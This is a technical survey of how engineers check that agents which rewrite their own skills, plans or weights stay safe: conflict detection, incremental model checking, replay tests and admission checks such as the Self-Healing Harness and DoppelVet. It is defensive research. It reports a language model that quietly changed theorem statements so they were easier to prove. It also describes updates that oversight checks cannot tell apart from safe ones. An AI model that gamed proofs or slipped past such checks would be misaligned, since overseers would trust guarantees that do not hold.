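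Ordinary logs can mislead here, because agents tend to load several skills at once for hard tasks. SkillSmith therefore randomly leaves out some retrieved skills during training. This can reveal a conflict that no written condition covers, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose each skill is left out 20% of the time and scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.4. By the formula of Wei and colleagues, estimating one interaction with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 625 runs in which both skills are retrieved. For pairs never retrieved together, the estimate stays at its starting value of zero, which looks the same as evidence of no conflict. The model also has no terms for interactions among three skills. Leaving out strategies at random is unsuitable for a vehicle operating among people if any of those strategies protects them.

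Accuracy on a set of search questions fell from 33.7% to 26.6% without the mechanism that manages skills and their interactions. That mechanism also decides which skills to load and retire, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from losing the interaction terms.

SkillSmith also records each combination of edits that caused a failure and blocks that combination until one of the components involved changes. Truth maintenance systems have long used such records, called nogoods. Without them, the share of tasks that got worse after a SkillSmith update rose from 2.1% to 7.6%.

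*SkillPyramid* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule about content instead. It merges two skills only if their triggers, inputs, steps and outputs are nearly equivalent, and keeps skills separate if their applicability conditions or steps conflict. If skills share only one part, it extracts that part as a smaller skill that the others can call.

This caution is sensible because merging strategies can drop a condition. In both the alcove wait and the bay wait, the vehicle pulls aside during a shift change. Merging them carelessly might produce "wait in any recess" and drop the requirement that no exit be nearby. Xiong and colleagues checked samples of their system's output by hand and found errors in 2 of 20 extracted skills and 4 of 20 more general ones. Keeping conflicting skills separate avoids such errors but does not determine which one the agent should follow.

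### Resolving a conflict

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, lists ten ways to update a skill library, including refining, merging, splitting and pruning. For a conflict between a new strategy and a stored one, there are five main choices:

| Choice | For the bay wait and rerouting | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the new strategy | Never wait in the bay | Behaviour stays familiar | Keeps any fault in the old strategy |
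| Narrow a condition | Reroute, except while waiting in a marked bay during a shift change | Changes only the cases that clash | The vehicle must recognise the exception |
| Rank the two | Waiting takes priority over rerouting | Works even if the conditions are hard to separate | Applies in unforeseen overlaps too |
| Replace the old strategy | Remove rerouting | Gets rid of a faulty strategy | Loses it where it worked |
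| Ask a person | A supervisor decides | Adds knowledge the system lacks | Takes time |

Unless the new strategy violates a safety goal, narrowing is usually the best starting point, because it preserves both strategies where they work. Here the vehicle would still reroute around an ordinary blockage. The exception also needs a limit, such as the eight minutes in the bay wait's contract. Without one, the vehicle could wait indefinitely if it failed to notice that the crowd had gone.

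SkillFusion follows a similar order. It resolves hard conflicts by limiting each instruction to its own context where it can, and otherwise sets an explicit priority. For soft conflicts, it writes a common instruction and checks it against both originals. On three sets of agent tasks, its merged skills achieved success rates 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points higher than merged text that a language model had written, criticised and revised.

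Engineers also need to check the rankings for cycles. If they settle conflicts one pair at a time, they may rank waiting above rerouting, rerouting above charging, and charging above waiting. When all three apply, the vehicle has no top choice. A single ordered list avoids this, but engineers must then rank strategies that may never apply at the same time.

Replacement makes sense if the old strategy was wrong wherever it applied. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) moves a skill to a "graveyard" when its score falls too low and blocks any other skill with the same name from the library. Without the graveyard, accuracy on spreadsheet tasks fell from 56.5% to 50.4%. But the block covers only the name, so the same bad advice could return under a new one. A skill's score also depends partly on the results of tasks in which the agent retrieved it, so a good skill's score can fall because the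 agent retrieved a bad skill with it.

Asking a person is worth the delay if the conflict depends on something outside the system's records, such as how often workers use the bay, or if a mistake could hurt someone. Until the person answers, the vehicle needs a safe default, such as staying where it is if it isn't blocking anyone.

### Finding conflicts in a large library

A library of 200 strategies contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 groups of three (triples). A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 332 hours for the pairs and more than ten working years for the triples. A program that took one second for each would finish the pairs in under six hours and the triples in about 15 days. Adding a strategy to an already checked library creates only 200 new pairs to compare, but also 19,900 new triples.

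Overlap tests reduce the work by skipping pairs of strategies that cannot apply together. SkillFusion's strictest test compares two instructions only if they concern the same type of behaviour, such as format or tool use, and their scopes overlap. In an audit by Huang and colleagues, this test missed 24 incompatible pairs. They then added a second check for instructions with an uncertain type or scope, a scope that covers everything, or very similar meanings. This check recovered 14 of the 24, and the system still had to examine only 7.8% to 19.0% of all possible pairs. If the same percentages held for the 200 strategies, the system would have to examine about 1,550 to 3,780 pairs.

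The shortcut still misses ten pairs. An overlap test depends on correct descriptions of when each strategy applies. If it only checks whether two strategies can apply at the same moment, it will also miss the trouble the crates cause after their strategy has finished.

Dependency records catch that case if both strategies list the bay. If 12 of the 200 strategies list it, the system can compare those 12 with each other (66 pairs and 220 triples), then do the same for every other shared object or condition. SkillSmith uses the same kind of record to limit its checks when a tool's interface changes. Wei and colleagues prove that checking the altered components and everything that calls them is enough to establish whether each call still matches its tool. The proof does not cover a tool that keeps its interface but starts returning wrong answers.

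Three strategies can conflict even when no two of them do. If each leaves something 0.7 m wide in the vehicle's 2 m corridor, any two leave a gap of 0.6 m, but all three would need 2.1 m. For a shared quantity like width or battery charge, the system can add up the most that all the strategies could use at once instead of examining every triple. If the total is within the limit, no group of strategies can exceed it. If the total is too high, the system can look for the strategies responsible.

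Another shortcut is to check only the strategies a system is about to use. Skill-V loads at most 11 skills for a task, which makes at most 55 pairs and 165 triples. *One Skill Too Many* points out that whether two skills conflict may depend on a request that does not exist when someone installs them, and checking just before use helps with this too. But a check at that point leaves little time to ask a person, and it covers only the loaded skills, so it would miss crates that an earlier task had left in the bay.

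## Proving that a learned change preserves the safety goals

Comparing strategies in pairs can reveal a conflict, but finding none does not prove that the safety goals hold. A proof has to cover every sequence of events that a plan allows, including those nobody has observed. Gordon worked out how to produce such a proof for agents that keep learning. The agents verify their plans before deployment, change them while running, and verify them again after each change. Most of the work aims to make this repeated check fast or to show when an agent can skip it.

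### Plans as finite-state automata

Gordon represents a plan as a *finite-state automaton*, a set of states joined by transitions. Each state stands for part of a task, and each transition has a condition that specifies which actions trigger it. In the example of the two rovers and the lander, the far rover collects samples and hands them to the near rover, which takes them to the lander. At every time step, each agent picks an action that its state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. When the lander is in its transmitting state, it follows these rules:

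| Lander's action | Near rover's action | Lander's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit | Receive | Receiving |
| Pause | Receive | Pausing |
| Transmit or pause | Deliver | Transmitting |

The plan doesn't determine which of the allowed actions an agent will choose, so it describes a set of possible action sequences. For a plan S, Gordon calls this set L(S) and includes only infinite sequences. The plan satisfies a property if every sequence in L(S) does.

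The example's invariance property, P1, is that the near rover never delivers while the lander transmits. Its response property, P2, is that the lander eventually receives something after every delivery by the far rover. Both properties depend on several agents, so checking each plan separately is not enough. The *product* of the plans is an automaton with a state for every combination of the agents' states, here 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. It has a transition only if each agent's plan allows that agent's part of the transition.

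*Model checking* builds a finite model of a system and searches every reachable state for a violation. For P1, the search starts from each initial state, follows every transition, and reports an error if the near rover can deliver while the lander transmits. P2 is harder to check because no single step breaks it. A violation is an endless sequence in which the far rover delivers and the lander never receives anything afterwards. Because the model is finite, any endless sequence must contain a cycle. The checker therefore adds a small automaton that records whether a delivery is still waiting for a reception, and looks for a reachable cycle in which the wait never ends. When it finds a violation of either property, it returns the path as a counterexample. Gordon's checker found no violations in the original plans.

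The drawback of this method is the size of the product. If each agent has 45 states, three agents have 91,125 joint states and five have about 185 million.

### A safe change and an unsafe one

If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the transmit action from its plan without another check. P1 still holds because the lander no longer transmits. P2 still holds because every remaining sequence was already possible under the old plan, where every delivery by the far rover led to a reception.

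Now suppose the transmitter works and the lander learns to keep transmitting for longer. It removes the transition from transmitting to receiving, and the actions that used to trigger it now leave the lander in its transmitting state. Gordon calls this kind of change "stay". It looks cautious, since it gives the lander no new action and no new state, but it breaks P1:

| | Far rover | Near rover | Lander |
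|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Collecting | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Action | Deliver | Receive | Transmit |
| Next state under the old plan | Delivering | Delivering | Receiving |
| Next state under the new plan | Delivering | Delivering | Transmitting |
| Action now possible | Deliver | Deliver | Transmit |

Under the old plan, the near rover became ready to deliver just as the lander became ready to receive. The new plan removes this coordination. It also breaks P2, because the lander stays in its transmitting state while the near rover delivers, and the near rover keeps delivering while the lander transmits. This can continue forever, so the lander may never receive the samples that the far rover handed over.

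### Why removing behaviour preserves properties

Let S be the old plan and S′ the new one. A change that only removes behaviour is safe because every sequence in L(S′) is also in L(S), so any property that holds for every sequence in L(S) also holds for every sequence in L(S′). This is true whatever the size of the plan. The argument fails for changes that add behaviour, because the original check didn't cover the new sequences.

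Deleting a transition between a trigger and its response does not break a response property in the model, because any sequence that relied on that transition no longer exists and so cannot violate the property. The proof relies on this, but it also means that a plan can satisfy its properties by doing very little. If a change removes every sequence, L(S′) is empty and the plan satisfies every property, including contradictory ones. Gordon notes that the learner must check for this, but leaves efficient methods to later work. The check would not catch every useless plan. For example, if the lander's transmit action is deleted, the lander still has many possible sequences and satisfies P1 and P2, but no data reaches Earth.

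Dead ends are more dangerous. Suppose the delivery vehicle's plan allows only braking after a stop signal, and the vehicle then learns not to brake on a stretch of wet floor. In the model, a signal on that stretch leaves the vehicle with no allowed action, so the sequence ends. L(S′) contains only endless sequences, so it excludes this one, and the stop goal still counts as satisfied. In the factory, the worker still gives the signal and the vehicle doesn't brake. Gordon assumes that the learner keeps every plan complete, meaning that it specifies a next state whatever the other agents do. Engineers who rely on the removal principle need to enforce this condition.

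The principle also covers only properties that must hold for every behaviour. A property such as "the vehicle can still reach its charger from here" requires at least one suitable behaviour, and a deletion may remove the last one. Engineers should therefore check separately that the system can still do its job.

### Which changes preserve which properties

Gordon classifies changes by their effect on a plan's transitions. "Kept" in this table means that no new check is necessary.

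| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or an action, or narrow a condition | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state | Kept | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Make a condition keep the agent in its current state ("stay") | Kept | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
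| Add a transition or an action, or broaden a condition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Move a condition to a new transition to another state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The "one plan" columns apply to a single agent or to a team that follows one joint plan. The last column applies when each agent changes its own plan.

An invariance property depends only on which actions are reachable. A "stay" change to a single plan makes no new actions reachable, so the property still holds. A response property can fail because the agent may now remain in one state forever without giving the response. When agents have separate plans, even invariance is not guaranteed. For example, the change could let the lander transmit while the near rover delivers, a combination the old plans never allowed even though each action was already reachable.

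Letting the delivery vehicle stay in its marked bay instead of rerouting is also a "stay" change. The vehicle's plan already allowed it to be in the bay, so the change cannot break an invariance property of that plan. Without the eight-minute limit, the change could break the requirement that every order eventually leads to a delivery. If other vehicles use the bay, engineers also need to recheck the invariance properties. The alcove wait adds a new transition, so it needs a full or incremental check in any case.

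### Rechecking only what changed

When a change is not guaranteed to preserve the safety goals, an agent can often avoid repeating the whole check. Suppose three agents have 45 states each and can take 12 joint actions. The transition table for their product then has 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. If one agent changes where it goes from one of its states under one joint action, only 45² = 2,025 entries need updating. Any new violation must pass through one of these entries, so the checker can start its search there instead of at the initial states.

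Gordon also designed faster tests for one kind of change, broadening a condition. These tests do not search the plan. For an invariance property, the test checks only whether any newly allowed action is forbidden. For a response property, the test rejects the change if a new action is a trigger, or if the old actions on the transition were all responses and a new one is not.

The following times are averages over 30 runs with randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each. They include the time to rebuild the product where necessary.

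| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest incremental check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one table entry | Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | About 230 |
| Any one table entry | Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | About 8 |
| Broader condition | Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 |
| Broader condition | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million |

The half-billion-fold speedup that Gordon reports depends heavily on the experiment. The full check took 48 minutes because it found an average of 12,553 errors per run, and each error could start another long search. In the runs that changed an arbitrary table entry, no errors occurred and the full check took less than a second. The original plans had also been made to satisfy the response property by leaving out its trigger, so they never had to respond. On the task where the full check took 48 minutes, a more general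 incremental algorithm took 2,424 seconds (about 40 minutes), and the difference was not statistically significant.

The fastest test never accepts an unsafe change, but half of its predictions at this size were false alarms. It is still useful because an agent can try many alternatives in the time one full check takes, or run a slower check only on the changes that the quick test rejects. Neither kind of check covers probabilities or deadlines, such as the two-second limit in the vehicle's stop goal. Engineers could count time steps within the plan's states, but this would make the product larger.

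### Changed neural controllers

Retraining a neural network can change many weights at once, and each may affect the output for a wide range of inputs. The network has no separate transitions to edit, so verifiers prove statements about whole regions of input, such as "whenever a person is within 1 m, the commanded speed is at most 0.5 m/s". They calculate bounds on what each neuron can output. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the statement holds, they split the problem into cases, which form a tree.

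*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) is an early work on reusing verification results after a network changes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that the new network must have the same architecture and similar weights. The verifier uses the old network's branch-and-bound tree to decide which cases to split. This reduces the search, but the bounds depend on the weights, so the verifier still has to check the cases for the new network.

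A verifier can reuse more of an old proof when the network stays the same and the new check covers only some of the old inputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of neuron states it has shown to be impossible. These combinations remain impossible when the set of inputs is narrowed, just as a property of all behaviours still holds when some behaviours are removed. Reusing these records made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

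Reuse can also slow verification down. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are regions of values at a middle layer that a verifier has already proved safe. If a new query's values at that layer fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a simplified form of their model, the speedup is

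S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of queries that match, and c is the overhead as a fraction of the normal cost. With seven layers, a template after the second and an overhead of 10%, an 80% match rate makes verification about 1.9 times as fast. At a 10% match rate, it is about 3% slower than verification without templates. Das and colleagues built a tool that predicts the match rate from a small sample and drops templates if they are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as an earlier template method.

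Systems made of separate parts offer larger time savings. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports a test in which a new group joined a platoon of vehicles. Reusing the existing controllers and some of their local proofs cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61. These gains are far smaller than Gordon's, probably because a change to one network's weights rarely leaves most of the proof unaffected.

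Another approach is to prove in advance which changes to the weights are safe. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do this for reinforcement learning, which makes their method a neural counterpart to Gordon's safe changes. It has three steps:

1. List every state in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there.
2. Calculate how far each weight can move before the proof that the agent chooses a safe action in all those states no longer holds. These limits form a box around the current weights.
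3. Train on the new task with any gradient-based method, and after each update move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

The proof in the second step uses a threshold. Suppose a state has k safe actions, and the agent gives them a total probability above k/(k + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(k + 1). The most likely action must therefore be safe. With three safe actions, for example, a total above 75% is enough.

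Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained on a second map with the holes in different places. All the methods they compared mastered the second map, but they differed in how safely the agent then crossed the first one:

| Training on the second map | Safe runs on the first map |
|---|---|
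| No restriction | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% |
| Weights kept inside the proven box | 100% |

The guarantee requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most likely action. It also covers only the first map, so the agent could still fall into a hole while learning the second. For the delivery vehicle, such a box could preserve correct behaviour in the situations engineers had listed, but would not show that a new strategy for shift changes was safe.

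The method builds on a more general one that Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues present in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). Their definition of a safe update requires the guarantee to hold whatever data the update uses, and they point out that never changing the weights trivially satisfies it. If a system must preserve several earlier tasks, each update has to stay inside all of their boxes, so every added task can only reduce the room for learning. When the requirement concerns average performance on a data distribution, engineers have to estimate that performance from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

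### Programs and proofs written by AI

Language-model agents often store strategies as programs, which engineers can verify against contracts. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepts a program only if it meets its postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition. A verified fallback replaces unacceptable outputs from the models that the program calls, so the proof holds for any model weights and later fine-tuning requires no new proof.

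Across four kinds of task, the accepted programs never violated their contracts. In one test, the agents had to add the annotations that Dafny needed to verify existing programs, and they succeeded in 97.0% of cases, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. Many programs that met their contracts did poorly at their tasks, so Banerjee and colleagues selected among the verified programs by performance.

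*Lean4Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents' workflows, using the proof language Lean. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94%. This may be because the check improved them, or because well-designed workflows are more likely to pass.

When a program changes, engineers need to know which of its proofs remain valid. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) presents agents that design hardware and software for AI and record which constraints each proof uses. After a change, the system rechecks the altered parts and everything that depends on them. The paper proves that the remaining proofs stay valid if the dependencies contain no cycles, the records are complete, and the system rechecks everything affected. Ensuring that the records are complete is the hardest of these conditions to meet, as it is for truth maintenance systems.

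A proof can also stop working even when the program's behaviour has not changed. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested AI-written Lean proofs after the programs were rewritten in ways certified to preserve their behaviour. Some proofs failed because they relied on details of the old code. A broken proof is therefore a reason to look for a new one before rejecting the change.

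Finding a new proof used to take a lot of expert effort, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on AI-written proofs, gives this as the reason verified software is rare. Language models can now do much of this work. Their mistakes waste time but cannot pass as proofs, because a program called a proof assistant checks each step. *ProofCoder* (2026) describes an agent that directs its own search for proofs about software and outperforms earlier systems.

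AI can both write and repair proofs. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how the coding agent Codex helped repair a proof about a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. The original proof did not cover data that programs could modify after creating it, and supporting such data broke a condition the proof relied on. The paper also cites earlier work in which Claude Code proved part of a compiler correct in a few days. A few days is fast enough for a planned update, but too slow for a vehicle that has to respond to the crowd in front of it.

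The main risk is that the AI proves the wrong statement. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that silently changed statements to make them easier to prove. The problem became apparent only during the proof of the main theorem. Suppose an agent could not prove the vehicle's distance goal and added the precondition that nobody is ever within 1 m. The proof assistant would accept the result, even though it would not limit how fast the vehicle passes people. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

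Even when proofs require fewer resources, someone still has to write the right specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for language-model agents, lists three unsolved problems: translating natural language into formal requirements, reducing the resources verification requires, and scaling to larger systems.

### The gap between the model and the world

The standing objection to all these methods is that a proof covers a model, and the world may not match it. The plans in Gordon's rover example assume that each agent correctly observes what the others do. Suppose the near rover receives samples while the lander transmits, but the lander misreads this as a delivery. The lander stays in its transmitting state while the near rover moves to its delivering state. The near rover can then deliver during a transmission, which breaks P1 even though the verified plans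 are unchanged.

The mismatch is likely to grow for systems that learn. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) expect that such systems will have to act during operation in states they have never encountered before. A model checker would also approve the vehicle's wait in the alcove, because the vehicle's map does not show the fire exit.

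One response is to bring the model closer to the software that runs. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, note that early work on verifying agent programs checked an abstract version of each program. A later tool checked the programs' actual executions, but it took nine hours to check a property that an abstract model checker handled in 65 seconds. Yang and Holvoet automatically translate programs into models that they prove equivalent, then use fast existing checkers. They tested this on a logistics system with three mobile robots. This approach removes mismatches between program and model as a source of error, but the program's description of its surroundings can still be wrong.

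Engineers can also include failures in the model. If they allow the lander to misread an action, the checker will find the violation of P1, and the engineers can then require the rover to wait for confirmation before it delivers. Yang and Holvoet's programs can assign a probability of success to each action, so a checker can calculate how likely a violation is. The result depends on how accurate those probabilities are, and each added failure makes the model larger.

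Ellis and colleagues describe a third response, which is to combine proofs at design time with monitoring during operation. The proof depends on stated assumptions, such as "the map shows every fire exit" or "the brakes stop the vehicle within half a metre". A monitor checks the ones it can measure, and the system switches to a safe default if one fails. The vehicle can check the brakes by measuring its stopping distance, but it can check the map only if its sensors can recognise fire exits. It cannot check unstated assumptions.

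## Testing a learned change by replay

Most learned changes come without a proof. Engineers may have no model of the system's surroundings, and nobody can calculate in advance how a language model will respond to a new note in its memory. Engineers can still test the change on a copy of the system before the real system keeps it. This gives weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the cases they test.

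### The procedure

The test uses two kinds of recorded case. The failures that prompted the change show whether it works. *Protected cases* are recorded cases that the system handled correctly and that a learned change must not spoil. An *evaluator*, which may be a test, a program, a model or a person, scores the behaviour in each case. The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the system's state, including its strategy library, into a simulator or other test environment.
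2. Apply the change to the copy and alter nothing else.
3. Replay the failures that prompted the change.
4. Replay the protected cases.
5. Accept, reject or postpone the change under a rule chosen beforehand.
6. From time to time, replay the protected cases with all the accepted changes active.

In the earlier example, the delivery vehicle passed one rider too fast and then learned to slow down for every cart. Suppose its new speed is 0.4 m/s. On the copy, it passes the recorded rider at a safe speed. But in a protected case, it takes 30 seconds to pass a 12 m row of parked carts, up from 10. The engineers can then ask for a narrower rule that covers only carts with riders.

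*SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that edits one component of an agent at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so that engineers can attribute differences between them to that edit. Some differences can still be due to chance, because a language-model agent may act differently each time it repeats a task.

Replay also needs surroundings that respond to the system. If the copy of the vehicle stops where the original drove on, the people in a fixed recording will walk straight through it. Engineers must therefore simulate how people would react, and the result depends on that simulation. For a software agent, they can often restore the files and databases and run the task again, but they must use harmless stand-ins for actions such as sending an email.

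### The Self-Healing Harness

A harness is the software around a language model, such as its instructions, memory and tools. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write rules for itself but had a separate program decide whether to keep them. The program scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. If progress stalls or drops and a step has also failed, the program stores the session for replay and notifies the agent, which can then propose a rule.

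The program replays up to three failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases. It keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The score that the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case.
- No measured score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

A loss therefore outweighs any gain. The agent can use the rule while it is still being tested, which may be acceptable for office software but not for a vehicle driving near people.

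Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness, which gave 16 pairs of runs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Replay settled the decision for about 800 of the proposals:

| Result of replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the failure, with no loss found | 420 | Kept |
| Improved the failure but damaged a case that had worked | 211 | Rejected |
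| Did not improve the failure | 172 | Rejected |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed or reduced the failure that prompted them but did damage elsewhere. These made up a third of the 631 rules that helped with their original failure, and all 211 would have been kept if only that failure had been tested.

The true proportion could be higher, because two protected cases cover little of what a rule might damage. The harness also stores only sessions in which something went wrong and protects the good scores from those sessions, so a task that went well throughout never becomes a protected case.

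The true proportion could also be lower, because some of the losses may be due to chance. Five replayed cases with five scores each give 25 comparisons. If each score had an independent 2% chance of randomly dropping by 0.05, the harness would reject about 40% of harmless rules (1 − 0.98²⁵). Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two differences were statistically significant. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on 166 tasks rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The other agent in each pair wrote no rules, so the results do not show how much the admission check contributed. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that kept every rule it wrote. The harness increased spending by 72%, and runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

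When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the harness uses a *forward trial*. It lets the agent use the rule for three more sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. If the harness has no earlier record, it assumes that the failure used to occur in every session. Under that assumption, a rule with no effect passes unless the failure occurs in all three sessions. If the failure really occurs in half of all sessions, such a rule has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of acceptance. The trial also includes no protected cases. The harness could not use replay on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and it kept all 70 rules the agents proposed there.

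The scores covered task completion, coherence, correct use of tools and similar aspects of reliability, but not safety. The delivery vehicle's wait in the alcove could easily pass such a test. Tayebati and colleagues point out that engineers could add safety signals to the same check. For the vehicle, each safety goal would need its own score, and engineers should reject a change that causes any new violation, without allowing a 0.05 margin.

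### Weighing gains against losses

For ordinary performance, some loss may be worth accepting. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how much. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, L the contribution of those tasks to the agent's overall gain, and δ the largest average change allowed on tasks it already handles. The overall gain is then at least

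L − (1 − Z)δ.

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and δ is 3 percentage points, the possible loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. A change that repaired a tenth of the failures would add only 2 points, so this rule would reject it. As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to repair, and once it succeeds at about 97% of its tasks, no change can pass the test with the same δ, even with perfect measurement. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule for this stage that uses evidence of the candidate's own losses instead of assuming the largest loss allowed.

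Such averages are unsuitable for safety goals, for the same reason as a single score that combines safety with delivery time.

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that if each update may score slightly lower than the previous version, the total possible loss is the sum of those allowances. Ten updates that each lower a protected score by 0.04 could take it from 0.9 to 0.5 while passing every test. The Self-Healing Harness avoids this for the cases it replays by comparing every candidate's score with the one recorded when it first stored the case.

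### Turning protected cases into lasting tests

Skill-V's evidence test, described earlier, compares a revised rubric with a sample of past runs. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches tests to each of an agent's skills and reuses them when the skill changes. A language model writes eight tests per skill from up to 64 past runs. A test may require a certain result or intermediate step, or forbid a pattern seen in earlier failures.

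Testing intermediate steps can reveal losses that don't show up in the final answer. In one example, an agent changed how it ranked search results and accidentally dropped the step that removed duplicates. Its answers stayed the same whenever the results contained no duplicates, but a test that required the step caught the omission.

A change that passes all the tests becomes the new version. If more than half of the tests end in critical failure, the system rejects the change. Otherwise, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair it. The tests stay fixed during these attempts because rewriting them could make them easier. Among repaired versions that passed, 9% did worse on old tasks not used in the tests when the tests were fixed, compared with 24% when the tests were rewritten for each attempt.

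Yi and colleagues tried the method with four ways of updating skills on three sets of tasks. Accuracy on old tasks ended 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher than without the tests, and accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. In a separate check on 600 prepared edits, half of them harmful, the method missed 11% of the harmful edits and rejected 8% of the others.

The benefit of replay depends on coverage, the share of old tasks that resemble at least one test. If the tests were perfectly reliable, the average loss after an accepted change could not exceed the uncovered share. In practice, covered tasks got worse after 4% of accepted changes and uncovered tasks after 18%. Covered tasks still accounted for more than half of the total loss because they made up 86% of all tasks.

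Tests based on history can also preserve old mistakes. When Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct, the tests blocked 31% of correct repairs. Dropping any test that contradicted a known right answer reduced this to 8%. The method was much weaker on irreversible actions, because the test environment resets after every case.

### Testing accepted changes together

A change can pass every test on its own and still do harm in combination with others. In one Self-Healing Harness run, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better than the agent without rules in the first quarter of its tasks (by 0.017) and slightly worse in the last quarter (by 0.016), while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the agent may have had more trouble finding the relevant ones. Chance may also have contributed, since this was one of only five runs with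 detailed records and some of the others improved over time.

The harness retests its whole set of rules on stored cases, but this could not catch the decline. The test checks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single stored case, but the decline was a small loss spread over many tasks, most of which the harness had never stored. Engineers could detect such a decline by also tracking the average score on new tasks.

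Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked directly for harmful combinations of updates. In one example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the agent's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Each is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a failure with both updates only if the other three runs were safe.

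| Test set | Pairs safe alone | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe together, although each update was safe alone and so was every pair. Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm.

Testing every combination of accepted changes is as impractical as testing every combination of strategies in a large library. Replaying all protected cases with every accepted change active takes far fewer runs but covers only the combinations those cases trigger. Zhang and colleagues therefore check likely combinations just before the agent acts on them.

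### Changes that look identical to a check

An admission check can use only the measurements it receives. Let r(u) be the measurements for an update u, and let g be the rule that turns them into a decision. For any two updates u and v,

if r(u) = r(v), then g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).

If a check cannot distinguish two updates, it must accept both or reject both. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls such updates *verifier-equivalent*. If one is safe and the other harmful, a stricter threshold cannot separate them, and the check needs more information.

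Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach a destination in a small simulated world with sushi on a conveyor belt. A hidden safety score records whether the agent disturbed the sushi. The check measured only points and steps, and four of the possible programs earned 50 points in five steps. Only two of those four left the sushi alone. The researchers found groups like this in four of the six simulated worlds they searched.

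The delivery vehicle has the same problem if its check measures only delivery times, because the parts may reach the workstation at the same moment whether the vehicle waits in the alcove or in the marked bay.

DoppelVet looks for the missing information by comparing behaviour:

1. It generates variants of the proposed update and keeps those with exactly the same measurements.
2. From these, it picks the variant whose visible behaviour differs most from that of the proposed update.
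3. It runs both from the same starting state and asks a language model whether the proposed update is riskier than the variant. It asks twice, with the order reversed, because order can influence such judgements.
4. It accepts the update if the average risk score is low and rejects it if the score is high.

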